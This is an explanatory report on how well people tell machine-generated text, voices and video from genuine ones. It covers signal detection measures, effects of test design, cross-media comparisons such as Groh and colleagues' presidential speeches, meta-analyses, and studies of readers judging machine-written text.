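# How well people detect machine-generated text, speech and video

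## What is being detected, and how is detection measured?

Human detection of synthetic media is people's unaided ability to tell whether a piece of writing, a voice or a video is synthetic, meaning that a machine made or altered it, or genuine. Psychologists, computer scientists and communication researchers study this ability with experiments. In most of them, participants read, hear or watch a series of synthetic and genuine items and say which is which. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people remain the first line of defence because much detection software cannot run in real time and is unavailable to the public.

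### The kinds of synthetic material

Machine-generated text comes from language models, software that has learned from a very large body of writing how passages tend to continue. From a short instruction, they can write an essay, a review or an email. Readers have only the words to judge by.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) classifies synthetic speech by what goes into the software. Text-to-speech software takes written words, works out how they should sound and generates a sound wave, in a voice that need not belong to a real person. Voice cloning usually starts from written words too, but the software also receives a numerical description of one person's voice, taken from recordings, and matches the output to it. Voice conversion takes one person's speech and keeps the words and pitch pattern, but replaces the timbre (the tone colour that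 makes a voice recognisable) with another person's.

One company may sell several kinds of synthetic voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used ElevenLabs for both generic voices, specified only by gender, age and accent, and clones, which needed about four minutes of recordings per speaker.

In lip-synced video, software redraws the mouth in real footage of a person to match a new soundtrack. Face-swapped video puts one person's face on another person's moving head. Both keep most of the original footage. In video generated from a prompt, a user describes a scene and the software produces every frame. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to make clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes this way. Not all of these synthetic clips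 are deepfakes, which this report defines as synthetic audio, images or video showing a person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

A single fake can also combine different kinds of material. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden that paired altered video with either a voice actor's imitation or text-to-speech tuned to the president's voice.

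### Three questions that studies often mix

A person who doubts a recording may be asking whether a machine made it, whether the speaker is who they claim to be, or whether the named person said these words. In an ordinary voice-cloning scam, all three answers indicate that the recording is fake, which is probably why people treat the questions as one. In other cases, one answer may indicate a fake while another does not.

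| Case | Did a machine make the voice? | Is it the named person speaking? | Did that person say this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster plays a clone of a relative's voice | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who has lost their speech talks through a clone of their own old voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A voice actor reads out a president's real speech | No | No | Yes |
| A voice actor performs an invented speech as the president | No | No | No |

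Lavan and colleagues describe beneficial uses of voice cloning, such as giving a voice back to someone who has lost theirs. A listener who calls that voice "fake" is right that a machine produced it, but wrong if they mean that the person isn't the one speaking. Text has the same problem, since a politician can put their name to a statement that a language model drafted.

Experimenters ask participants different questions. Ivory and colleagues asked whether a voice was "of a real person" or "artificially synthesized", which is a question about machines. Groh and colleagues mostly asked whether a political speech was a fabrication, but in one of their experiments every speech was real and participants had to say whether the president or a voice actor was speaking. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants were asked whether the speaker on screen was the named person, and a "yes"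 was counted as accepting the clip as authentic. In other experiments, participants hear two recordings and say whether the same person is speaking. A listener who answers "same" to a recording and its clone may be good at recognizing voices, and has not been asked whether either recording was made by a machine.

Sounding real is also different from being real. Lavan and colleagues had listeners rate how real each voice sounded from 0 to 100 and, in a separate task, classify it as human or AI-generated. Only the classification has a right answer, though their pilot test suggested that people treat the two tasks much alike.

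### Hit rate, false alarm rate, d′ and c

The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that people call synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they call synthetic. Both rates depend on people's skill at detection and on how readily they call something synthetic. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two influences.

In signal detection theory, as described in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), each item leaves an impression of some strength, here of being synthetic. Synthetic items leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell-shaped distributions for synthetic and real items overlap. The listener picks a threshold and answers "synthetic" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two distributions.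 Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the distributions cross.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% sits at 0, 84% at about +1 and 16% at about −1. The conversion stretches differences near the extremes, so going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.10. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. A positive c means a lean towards "genuine", because a high threshold leads to few "synthetic" answers, and a negative c means a lean towards "synthetic".

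Take two listeners, Anna and Ben, who each hear 100 synthetic and 100 genuine clips.

| | Synthetic clips right (hit rate) | Genuine clips right | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

For Anna, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52. Their difference, d′, is 1.05, and c is 0 because the two values cancel. For Ben, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64.

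Anna and Ben have the same accuracy. A University of Birmingham handout gives accuracy in a test with equal numbers of each kind as 0.5 + (hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, and both listeners have a gap of 40 points between the two rates, so both score 70%. But Ben lets through 10 fakes where Anna lets through 30, and he accuses 50 genuine speakers where she accuses 30. Which of them should answer the phones at a bank depends on how much harm each mistake does. People can also move their threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes it as flexible, adjusting to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. Ben could therefore become more trusting without getting better or worse at hearing the difference between real and fake voices.

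Synthetic items are the signal throughout this report, as in the work of Xue and colleagues, and figures from papers that use the opposite convention are converted. Ivory and colleagues, for instance, treat the human voice as the signal, so a positive c in their results means a bias towards answering "synthetic". Swapping the roles reverses the sign of c but does not change d′. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* uses "false positive" for a manipulated clip that a viewer accepts as genuine. That is a miss under the convention used here, so the hit rate is one minus the paper's false positive rate.

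Short tests can also make d′ impossible to calculate directly. Xue and colleagues showed each person nine synthetic and nine genuine videos. Anyone who identified all nine synthetic videos would have a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The researchers therefore used a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of videos of each kind. Nine hits out of nine becomes 9.5 out of 10, and a perfect score on all eighteen videos gives a d′ of about 3.29.

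### Truth bias

In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine defines truth bias as the tendency to believe or presume that another person's message is honest, whether or not it is, and credits the term to McCornack and Parks (1986). Researchers on synthetic media also use the term for the tendency to take things as genuine. The two tendencies differ slightly, because whether a message is honest doesn't depend on whether it is synthetic. A cloned voice, for example, can read out a true sentence. The tendency to take things as genuine appears as a positive c in the measures above.

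Suppose a third listener, Carl, has the reverse of Ben's scores, getting 50% of the synthetic clips and 90% of the genuine ones right. Like Ben, he has an accuracy of 70% and a d′ of 1.28, but his c is +0.64. He calls 70% of all clips genuine, compared with 50% for Anna and 30% for Ben. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* similarly describes truth bias in lie detection as changing the direction of people's errors without making them more accurate overall.

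When a test has unequal numbers of real and synthetic clips, however, the score depends on which kind a listener more often gets wrong. Levine describes a simple model from the study of lies, in which overall accuracy is the accuracy on honest messages times their share, plus the accuracy on lies times their share. On a test where only 20% of the clips are synthetic, this formula gives Carl 82%, Anna 70% and Ben 58%. If 80% are synthetic, Carl and Ben swap scores, even though their hearing hasn't changed. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate, the share of items that are synthetic. This matters even more on the telephone, where genuine callers far outnumber cloned ones.

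Laboratory figures for c may understate people's usual tendency to believe. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, distinguishes people in a "truth-default state", who believe honest messages and lies alike, from people whom an experimenter has asked to look for deceit. Participants in detection tests are nearly always in the second group.

Pooling people's answers can make d′ misleading. Carl's and Ben's answers together have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. That gives a d′ of 1.05, which is lower than either man's own, and a c of 0, as though neither had any bias. Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling only for people with similar sensitivity and bias. Many papers report only group rates, and a d′ calculated from those rates tends to be too low.

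The other weakness of d′ is that it is free of bias only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width "particularly suspect". A test that takes its fakes from several systems, some crude and some excellent, may well have a wider spread for synthetic items than for real ones. If that spread were 1.5 times as wide, Carl's advantage over Anna would disappear. Researchers can check for unequal widths with graded ratings, but not with two-way answers. Small differences in d′ between people with very different biases are therefore weak evidence that one person detects fakes better than the other.

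### How the design of a test moves the score

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 papers on cloned and other synthetic voices, whose set-ups varied widely. Listeners usually heard a single clip and chose between two labels. In one of the papers, they also heard a genuine and a synthetic clip together and had to say which was which.

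Pairs are easier than single clips because the listener doesn't need a threshold and only has to decide which clip seems more synthetic. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected score is the share of a bell curve that lies below d′/√2. Anna would score 77% and Ben and Carl 82%, with no change in skill. A percentage from pairs is therefore comparable with one from single clips only after conversion, and even then only approximately. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the predicted advantage sometimes fails to appear when people must tell two kinds of thing apart. Pairs are also rare in life, since someone who receives a cloned call can seldom hear the real relative at the same time for comparison.

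Some experiments include an "unsure" option. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, allowed "not sure" and counted it as neither answer. If people choose this option mostly for the hardest items and the analyst excludes those responses, accuracy will look higher than if the same people had been forced to choose.

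Feedback during a test also trains the participants. In their first experiment, Groh and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was right, but they did not do so in later experiments. Ivory and colleagues gave feedback only on three practice items for each task. Showing the same items again makes results even harder to interpret. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) combined corrective feedback with a second showing of the same videos, and acknowledges that any gain might come from memory of those clips. Replaying an item within a trial also gives participants another chance to catch a flaw. Ivory and colleagues let people play each voice once, while Xue and colleagues played their videos without sound in a continuous loop, so participants could watch for as long as they liked.

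Telling people how many fakes to expect mainly affects c. Someone who knows that half the items are synthetic, as participants did in the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, can notice that they have answered "genuine" many times in a row and correct for it. Unequal proportions can instead create a bias. *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, a study of letter recognition, deliberately used an 80/20 split to do this. Groh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 20% or 80% of the speeches were fabricated and participants did not know the proportion.

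Some studies select or edit the fakes before showing them to participants. Lavan and colleagues regenerated synthetic clips with audible faults and removed breaths and other noises from both the human and synthetic recordings. They reasoned that a deceiver would screen the output too. Xue and colleagues screened their generated videos for realism, then used a pilot test to choose the final set. For text, *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink (2021) in which a human selected the machine's best attempts. Hand-picked fakes are suitable for testing how well a careful fraudster could deceive people, but they are less informative about the average, unscreened synthetic clip. Cleaning up the genuine recordings may also make them harder to recognise as genuine.

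Test conditions vary just as much. Of the 12 voice papers that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, eight tested people online, through whatever speakers or headphones they had. Two used video-call software, and one of these played the clips through the call, where compression could add faults to the audio. The remaining two tested people in a laboratory. Most participants had no task other than listening for fakes.

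## Is a fake easier to spot as text, as sound or as video?

Scores depend so much on test design that comparing one laboratory's text test with another's video test shows little about which medium makes fakes easier to spot. A few research teams have therefore tested several media with one procedure. In the two largest projects that included video, people did best when they had both picture and sound, but the advantage over sound alone was five to nine percentage points in one project and less than one point in the other. The order of the remaining media varies from study to study.

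### The same speeches as transcript, sound and video

Groh and colleagues used 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half genuine and half fabricated. For the fakes, people wrote the scripts, professional impressionists performed them, and the team lip-synced real footage to the recordings. The researchers prepared each speech in seven forms: a transcript, a sound clip, a silent video, a video with sound, and subtitled versions of the last three. They randomly assigned the form in which each participant received a given speech, so the differences between forms cannot come from some speeches being easier than others.

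In Experiment 1a, 501 paid participants judged these speeches. Experiment 3 had 1,006 participants and used new fabrications with better-suited footage, some visual retouching and text-to-speech instead of the impressionists.

| Form | Accuracy in Experiment 1a | Accuracy in Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
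| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Participants in Experiment 1a were 64% accurate on silent video without subtitles. The formats ranked in much the same order among another 41,313 people who found the test website on their own, with accuracy ranging from 43% on transcripts to 83% on video with sound.

No machine wrote the transcripts, so the low scores on them do not show that machine-written text is hard to recognise. The researchers asked whether Biden or Trump had said the words, and a reader could only judge whether they sounded like something he would say. The collection also had a balance of speeches that fitted the president's known views and speeches that clashed with them, so political plausibility helped little. Outside the laboratory, a badly out-of-character statement is probably a better warning sign than it was here.

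In Experiment 1a, the fake audio came from human impressionists and contained no synthetic speech, so the 81% accuracy for sound measures how well people can tell a famous president from a mimic. Experiment 3 tested synthetic voices on their own, and accuracy on sound was 65%, seven percentage points above transcripts and nine below video with sound.

Accuracy on sound fell by 16 points between the two experiments, but the voices, the footage and the rules on feedback and advance information had all changed. Experiment 2, in which 302 people watched videos with sound, suggests that the voices caused the drop. Under the new rules, participants identified 83% of the deepfakes with an impressionist's voice, close to the 87% in Experiment 1a, but only 72% of those with text-to-speech. They correctly identified 86% of the genuine presidential videos. Calculated from these group rates, d′ was about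 2.0 for the impressionists and 1.7 for text-to-speech. Text-to-speech therefore fooled more people overall, but only 5 of the 16 speeches showed a clear difference between the two versions. The hardest deepfake to detect used a text-to-speech voice for Trump talking about his phenomenal respect for women.

Video with sound helped people more with fabricated speeches than with genuine ones. In Experiment 3, among participants for whom 20% of the speeches were fabricated, accuracy was 27 points higher with video and sound than with a transcript on fabricated speeches, and 12 points higher on genuine ones. Because accuracy rose on both, people were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Participants for whom 80% were fabricated were less likely than the 20% group to call a speech of either kind fabricated. They were 7 points more accurate on genuine speeches and 6 points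 less accurate on fabricated ones. Groh and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call so many speeches fabricated because they don't expect that many fakes.

A video with sound lets people look for flaws in both the picture and the sound. If the clues in each are independent, the best d′ a person can reach with both is the square root of the sum of the two squared values. For an unbiased participant in Experiment 1a, the scores for subtitled silent video and for sound correspond to d′ values of about 1.0 and 1.8. Together these give 2.0, or 84% accuracy, and people scored 86%. In Experiment 3 the same calculation predicts 69%, and people scored 74%. People may have beaten the predictions because some clues, such as a mouth that does not fit the words, exist only when picture and sound are combined. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many people. *Modeling Human Responses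 to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports a comparable result for social media posts. People recognised AI-made posts best when the posts combined text and pictures and worst when they were text alone, and a mismatch between words and picture generally led people to call a post AI-generated.

### Genuine footage makes a false voice more believable

In the experiments above, the picture was altered whenever the voice was false. Experiment 4 changed only the voice. An impressionist re-recorded the words of 16 genuine speeches by the president. The 206 participants heard one voice or the other, sometimes as sound alone and sometimes over the unaltered footage, and had to tell whether it was the president or the impressionist.

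| | Sound only | With the real footage |
|---|---|---|
| President's voice, right answers | 76% | 84% |
| Impressionist's voice, right answers | 85% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| c | −0.17 | +0.17 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, with the impressionist's voice as the signal. Adding the footage made people no better at telling the voices apart. It only shifted their threshold, so they accepted more voices of both kinds. A fake voice is therefore more likely to be accepted when played over genuine footage, provided the mouth matches the words as closely as it did here, where the impressionist repeated what the president had really said. If the words are invented, the forger has to alter the mouth, which may introduce flaws.

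### Strangers in five-second clips

People did far worse in *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,276 people in North America. Its clips lasted five to six seconds and mostly showed people the participants would not know, speaking one of 13 languages. Participants scrolled through a mock social media feed at their normal browsing pace. They received no feedback and did not know how many items were synthetic. All the synthetic items came from tools publicly available before 2024.

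Accuracy was 53.7% on sound, 50.7% on silent video and 54.5% on video with sound. Over the whole study, which also included still images, participants got 64.6% of genuine items right and 38.8% of synthetic ones. They could hardly tell the two kinds apart (d′ of about 0.1) and called most items genuine (c of about +0.3).

Thirty clips appeared in both halves of the study, with sound for one group of participants and without it for the other. Accuracy on these was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without, which looks like a smaller version of the effect Groh and colleagues found. But participants chose between two answers for silent video and four for video with sound: everything genuine, only the sound synthetic, only the picture synthetic, or both synthetic. With four answers, random clicking would score 25% if only the exact answer counted. It would score about 55% if any "synthetic" answer counted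 as right for a clip with something synthetic in it, because 23 of the 38 clips with sound were of that kind. The score of 54.5% for video with sound could therefore be well above chance or no better than it, so the benefit of adding sound is also uncertain.

Comparing only the clips that had sound avoids some of this difficulty. Participants correctly judged 49.0% of the clips in which both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% of those that paired a synthetic picture with genuine sound. The genuine sound seems to have made the fake picture more convincing, just as a genuine picture made a fake voice more convincing in Experiment 4.

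People also did slightly better in languages they spoke fluently. On sound alone, they scored 55.3% in those languages and 52.3% in foreign ones. On video with sound, they scored 56.5% and 52.0%.

### Text against sound

Unlike these two projects, *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) tested machine-written text, though it left out video. In the summer of 2022 the team recruited 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, and randomly assigned each to judge news articles, voice recordings or portraits. The language model GPT-3 wrote each synthetic article from the headline and summary of a real one. A text-to-speech system built on Tacotron 2 produced the synthetic recordings. Participants in the text and sound groups each judged 15 genuine and 15 synthetic items. The team analysed responses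 from 2,609 participants, after excluding people who had answered unusually fast or slowly or had given every item the same rating.

| Country | Text | Sound | Still faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.5% | 50.6% | 48.6% |
| Germany | 54.5% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| China | 52.5% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The researchers predicted that people would find synthetic text the least convincing, but concluded that synthetic sound was. In the table, this holds only for Germany, where the researchers found the synthetic recordings noisier and more "robotic" than those in the other languages. In the United States and China, people did slightly better on text than on sound.

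Frank and colleagues report that even without the German recordings, their statistical model predicted slightly more success with synthetic sound than with synthetic text. The difference is probably due more to listeners' suspicion of recordings in general than to skill at telling them apart. Chinese listeners rejected 45% of the synthetic recordings but also 42% of the genuine ones, compared with 28% and 26% in the United States. Chinese participants were less suspicious of text, rejecting 37% of the synthetic articles and 32% of the genuine ones.

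The team attributes its result to differences between the two generators. GPT-3 could continue a summary in many acceptable ways, whereas the speech system had to speak fixed words with believable pitch and rhythm. GPT-3 was also a far larger model, trained on far more data. If this explanation is right, the study compared an advanced text generator with a less advanced speech generator, and its ranking applies to those two products in 2022.

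### Sound alone as the hardest case

Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, found a different order with newer material. Their 36 observers were given a genuine user-made clip and an AI-generated one, one after the other, and had to pick out the synthetic one. They did so reliably, with the highest accuracy when they could see the clips and the lowest when they had only the sound. Eye-tracking showed that unnatural movement of living bodies caught the observers' attention more than distorted textures did.

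In both earlier projects, by contrast, people did better on sound than on silent video, most likely because the videos were made differently. In lip-synced video, nearly everything in the frame is genuine, so a viewer without sound has little to go on. Software that generates a whole scene has to produce every movement in it, which leaves many more places for errors. Fakes may therefore be easier to spot in whichever contains more machine-made material, the picture or the sound. The study cannot show how much better people do by sight than by hearing, because it had only 36 observers and presented clips in pairs, which makes the task easier.

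### What happens when the studies are pooled

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Its definition of "deepfake" is broader than the one given earlier and includes text.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
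|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| Sound | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Still images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |

The 95% intervals overlap too much to rank the formats by the averages in the third column, where sound is highest. A 95% interval is a range of values for the true average that are reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for sound is 45 points wide and contains the entire interval for video and nearly all of the one for text.

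Two intervals can overlap slightly while the averages still differ clearly, so it is safer to work out the uncertainty of the difference itself. If the averages are independent and their errors roughly normal, the 95% interval for sound's 10-point lead over text runs from about −17 to +37 points, and the interval for its 5-point lead over video runs from about −20 to +29. People could therefore be much better at spotting fakes in sound than in the other media, or a good deal worse.

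The intervals are wide mainly because studies disagree with one another, so adding participants to each study would not narrow them much. Their width implies that accuracy results for a single medium have a standard deviation of very roughly 25 to 30 points. The averages for text, sound and video are within 10 points of one another, so accuracy varies more between studies of the same medium than between media. With eight results for sound, one or two studies that used crude synthetic voices could raise the average considerably. Halving the width of the interval for sound would take about four times as many results, if they disagreed as much as the present ones.

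Studies of text and video used different participants, instructions and generations of software. A meta-analysis doesn't remove those differences, so gaps in detection rates may not be due to the medium alone. The ranking of the media depends on the measure, too. Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 results as odds ratios, which they convert to a 45% chance of detection for sound and 40% for both text and video, so video no longer leads text on that measure.

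A more recent review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), has the same weakness. It collected 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people recognise synthetic voices more easily than images, and images more easily than text. All three voice studies had results clearly above 50%, compared with 3 of 7 results on images and 2 of 24 on text. Ramos did not pool the results or include a category for video. The tally also puts text at a disadvantage, because the review bases each interval on the number of judges, and several of the text studies had eight or fewer. With eight judges, average accuracy has to reach about 85% for the whole interval to lie above 50%. Many of the text studies could therefore have failed to count as above chance even if their readers had some ability to spot machine-generated text.

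### Why the studies disagree

Groh and colleagues found 86% accuracy on video with sound in their first experiment, while Cooke and colleagues found 54.5%. Familiarity with the speaker probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Most people have heard Biden and Trump for years and can compare a clip with what they remember. In Groh and colleagues' Experiment 4, participants could tell the presidents from an impressionist 80% of the time, with no synthetic speech involved. People listening to a stranger can't make that comparison and have to find signs that a machine made the clip. None of these studies compared famous and unknown speakers with everything else held constant, so the size of the effect is unknown.

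Viewing time may also explain the difference. The presidential speeches lasted 21 seconds on average, and in the later experiments participants couldn't answer until at least 15 seconds had played. The clips used by Cooke and colleagues lasted six seconds, and although participants could replay them, the researchers periodically reminded them to browse at their usual speed. Cooke and colleagues suspect that such conditions lowered scores. Poor attention would also explain why participants scored low on synthetic items taken from existing published material, even though the researchers had checked that this material contained visible or audible traces of AI.

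Knowing what to expect seems to make little difference to how well people spot fakes. Accuracy on impressionist deepfakes barely changed when Groh and colleagues did not give participants feedback or tell them what share of the items was fabricated. Video with sound still had an advantage in a further experiment that did not mention fakes at all.

An implausible script can also hide a difference between media. Barari and colleagues (2021), whose study Groh and colleagues describe, tested people on 6 political deepfakes and 9 genuine videos and found no difference in accuracy between text, sound and video. Some of the deepfakes had scripts that were satirical or openly about deepfakes. In one, Trump announces the eradication of AIDS, which a reader of the transcript can reject as easily as a viewer can. A more plausible script would remove that clue and leave the reader with less to judge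 by than the viewer, who still has the face and voice.

Finally, the gap between text and speech looks wider in live conversation than in any of the studies above. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Jones and Bergen in which judges chatted in writing with a person and a machine. When the language model GPT-4.5 played a suitable persona, judges took it for the human more often than they did the real person. Speech systems did much worse in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where every system tested passed as human well under half the time, while judges recognised human speakers as human in up to 87% of spoken English dialogues.

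Animated video agents seem to be easy to spot too. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reports that 80.5% of people who had talked to one said they had realised within 10 seconds that it was AI. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers told people it was AI by asking how long they had taken to notice the AI agent. An agent in conversation also has to respond sensibly and at the right moment, which a fraudster who plays a prepared recording of a cloned voice mostly avoids having to do.

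### Does skill with faces carry over to voices?

The figures so far are averages, so they don't show whether the same people do well in every medium. A police force would need to know this to pick specialists. To test this, Ivory and colleagues had 172 people aged 18 to 30 each judge 40 still faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. Each face stayed on the screen for 2.75 seconds, the average length of a voice clip.

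Participants got 65.5% of the faces right and 54.0% of the voices. Their average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices, and they leaned towards "genuine" on both, more so with faces (c of +0.24, compared with +0.07). Frank and colleagues found the reverse in all three countries, with people doing worse on faces than on voices. The software had changed in the meantime. The faces in the earlier study came from StyleGAN2, a specialised portrait generator, and other researchers had checked them by hand for obvious faults. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly and voice clones from ElevenLabs. The change of order between 2022 and 2026 shows that a ranking of media means little without the names of the generators.

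The researchers found almost no link between how well people did with faces and how well they did with voices. People with a higher d′ for faces tended to have a slightly higher d′ for voices, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Face scores accounted for 2% of the variation in voice scores, a correlation of about 0.15. The researchers calculate that it would take 387 participants to establish a link of that size, and they argue that it would be too small to matter in practice.

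Chance affected the scores more than that argument allows for. With only 20 genuine and 20 synthetic voices, chance alone would scatter the measured d′ of equally skilled listeners with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The actual standard deviation was 0.45, so most of the differences between listeners were noise, which would weaken any correlation with face scores. Face scores also contained some noise, though less. After allowing for both, an observed correlation of 0.15 could reflect a true one of 0.3 to 0.4, with a wide margin on either side. The difficulty of the voice test added to the problem, since 35% of participants scored at or below chance on it, compared with 13% on faces. The researchers acknowledge that the tests differed in difficulty but maintain that a general ability should still have produced a correlation. Tests this short could easily have failed to reveal one.

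People who were confident about faces, however, were generally confident about voices too, and confidence in one test accounted for 66% of the variation in confidence in the other. But confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Participants averaged 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help separate a person's right answers from their wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

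Ivory and colleagues advise courts and police not to assume that an expert on synthetic faces is also an expert on synthetic voices. That is sensible until someone shows that the skill transfers. A test with a few hundred clips per person would give a much firmer answer, and it could include moving video, which this study did not.

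## How well do readers recognise machine-written text, and from what?

Readers vary so much in how well they recognise machine-written text that an average is a poor summary. Most people without practice do little better than guessing, but a few who often write and edit with language models make almost no mistakes on news and magazine articles.

### Ordinary readers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers in the United States to judge whether each of five passages was written by a human or a machine. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes of little more than 100 words. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the synthetic passages came from the language model GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when they came from its successor, GPT-3. They called roughly 35% of both the GPT-3 passages and the genuine ones synthetic,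 which means a d′ of about zero and a clear bias towards answering "genuine". They still chose "definitely" for about half of their answers.

The researchers then gave another 1,170 workers a short lesson before the GPT-3 test. Some read advice on which features to trust, some practised on three passages with explained answers, and some practised on three pairs of passages. Practice on single passages helped most, but that group still reached only 55% accuracy.

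Personal writing proved no easier to identify. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) tested readers on self-descriptions of the kind people write for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb. Readers got 50% to 52% right in the three main experiments. Neither a cash reward for accuracy (51.6%) nor feedback after each answer (51.2%) made a useful difference.

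Non-expert readers did slightly worse than chance at telling poems by famous poets from ChatGPT 3.5's imitations. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024), only 46.6% of their 16,340 judgments were right. Luck is very unlikely to produce a shortfall that large in so many judgments, so readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

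According to a summary by Nature Asia, the researchers think readers liked the synthetic poems better because they found them more direct and easier to understand. Readers expected to prefer human poetry, so they took the poems they liked for human work. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) takes a much lower view of the poems. This is compatible with the researchers' explanation, since a banal poem can be easier to enjoy than a difficult one.

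### Cues that mislead

The readers of the self-descriptions agreed with one another more often than by chance. Since their answers were hardly more accurate than guesses, Jakesch and colleagues concluded that the readers shared some wrong ideas about machine writing. To find these ideas, they compared features of the texts with the readers' answers and with the true source. A separate group of 1,300 people marked texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

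| Feature of the text | Effect on readers' answers | True source |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | More often "synthetic" | More often synthetic |
| Repetition | More often "synthetic" | More often synthetic |
| Grammatical mistakes | More often "synthetic" | More often genuine |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More often "synthetic" | More often genuine |
| First-person wording or family topics | More often "genuine" | No clear difference |

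Someone can exploit these habits to pass off machine-written text as human. When the team chose machine-written texts with features that readers associate with human writing, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

Bad cues only partly explain the readers' low accuracy. A simple rule based on the marks for nonsense and repetition identified 58.8% of the texts correctly, compared with the readers' 51.7%, and it had the advantage of pooling two or three people's impressions of each text. A reader who relied only on these two cues would still have made many mistakes.

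Clark and colleagues found similar confusion when they examined 150 of their readers' explanations. Readers mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. Some cited spelling and grammar mistakes as evidence of a machine and others as evidence of a person.

Feedback can correct some of these beliefs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, and the others 55.4%. Choosing between two passages is easier than judging one, so these scores correspond to roughly 61% and 54% on single passages. Readers without feedback tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and they did worse than chance when they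 felt most certain. Those with feedback relied less on readability, and their confidence came to match their accuracy more closely.

### Readers who work with language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether people or machines wrote 300 English non-fiction articles, averaging roughly 600 to 800 words. The 150 human-written articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. The freelancers saw the articles one at a time without titles, wrote a paragraph explaining each answer and received no feedback.

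In the first round of 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 56.7% of the synthetic articles as synthetic, but also about 52% of the genuine ones. Five people who often used them for writing labelled an average of 92.7% of the synthetic articles as synthetic, and 3.3% of the genuine ones. These group rates give a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second.

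Only the five experienced readers continued. The later rounds changed the model or tried to disguise its writing.

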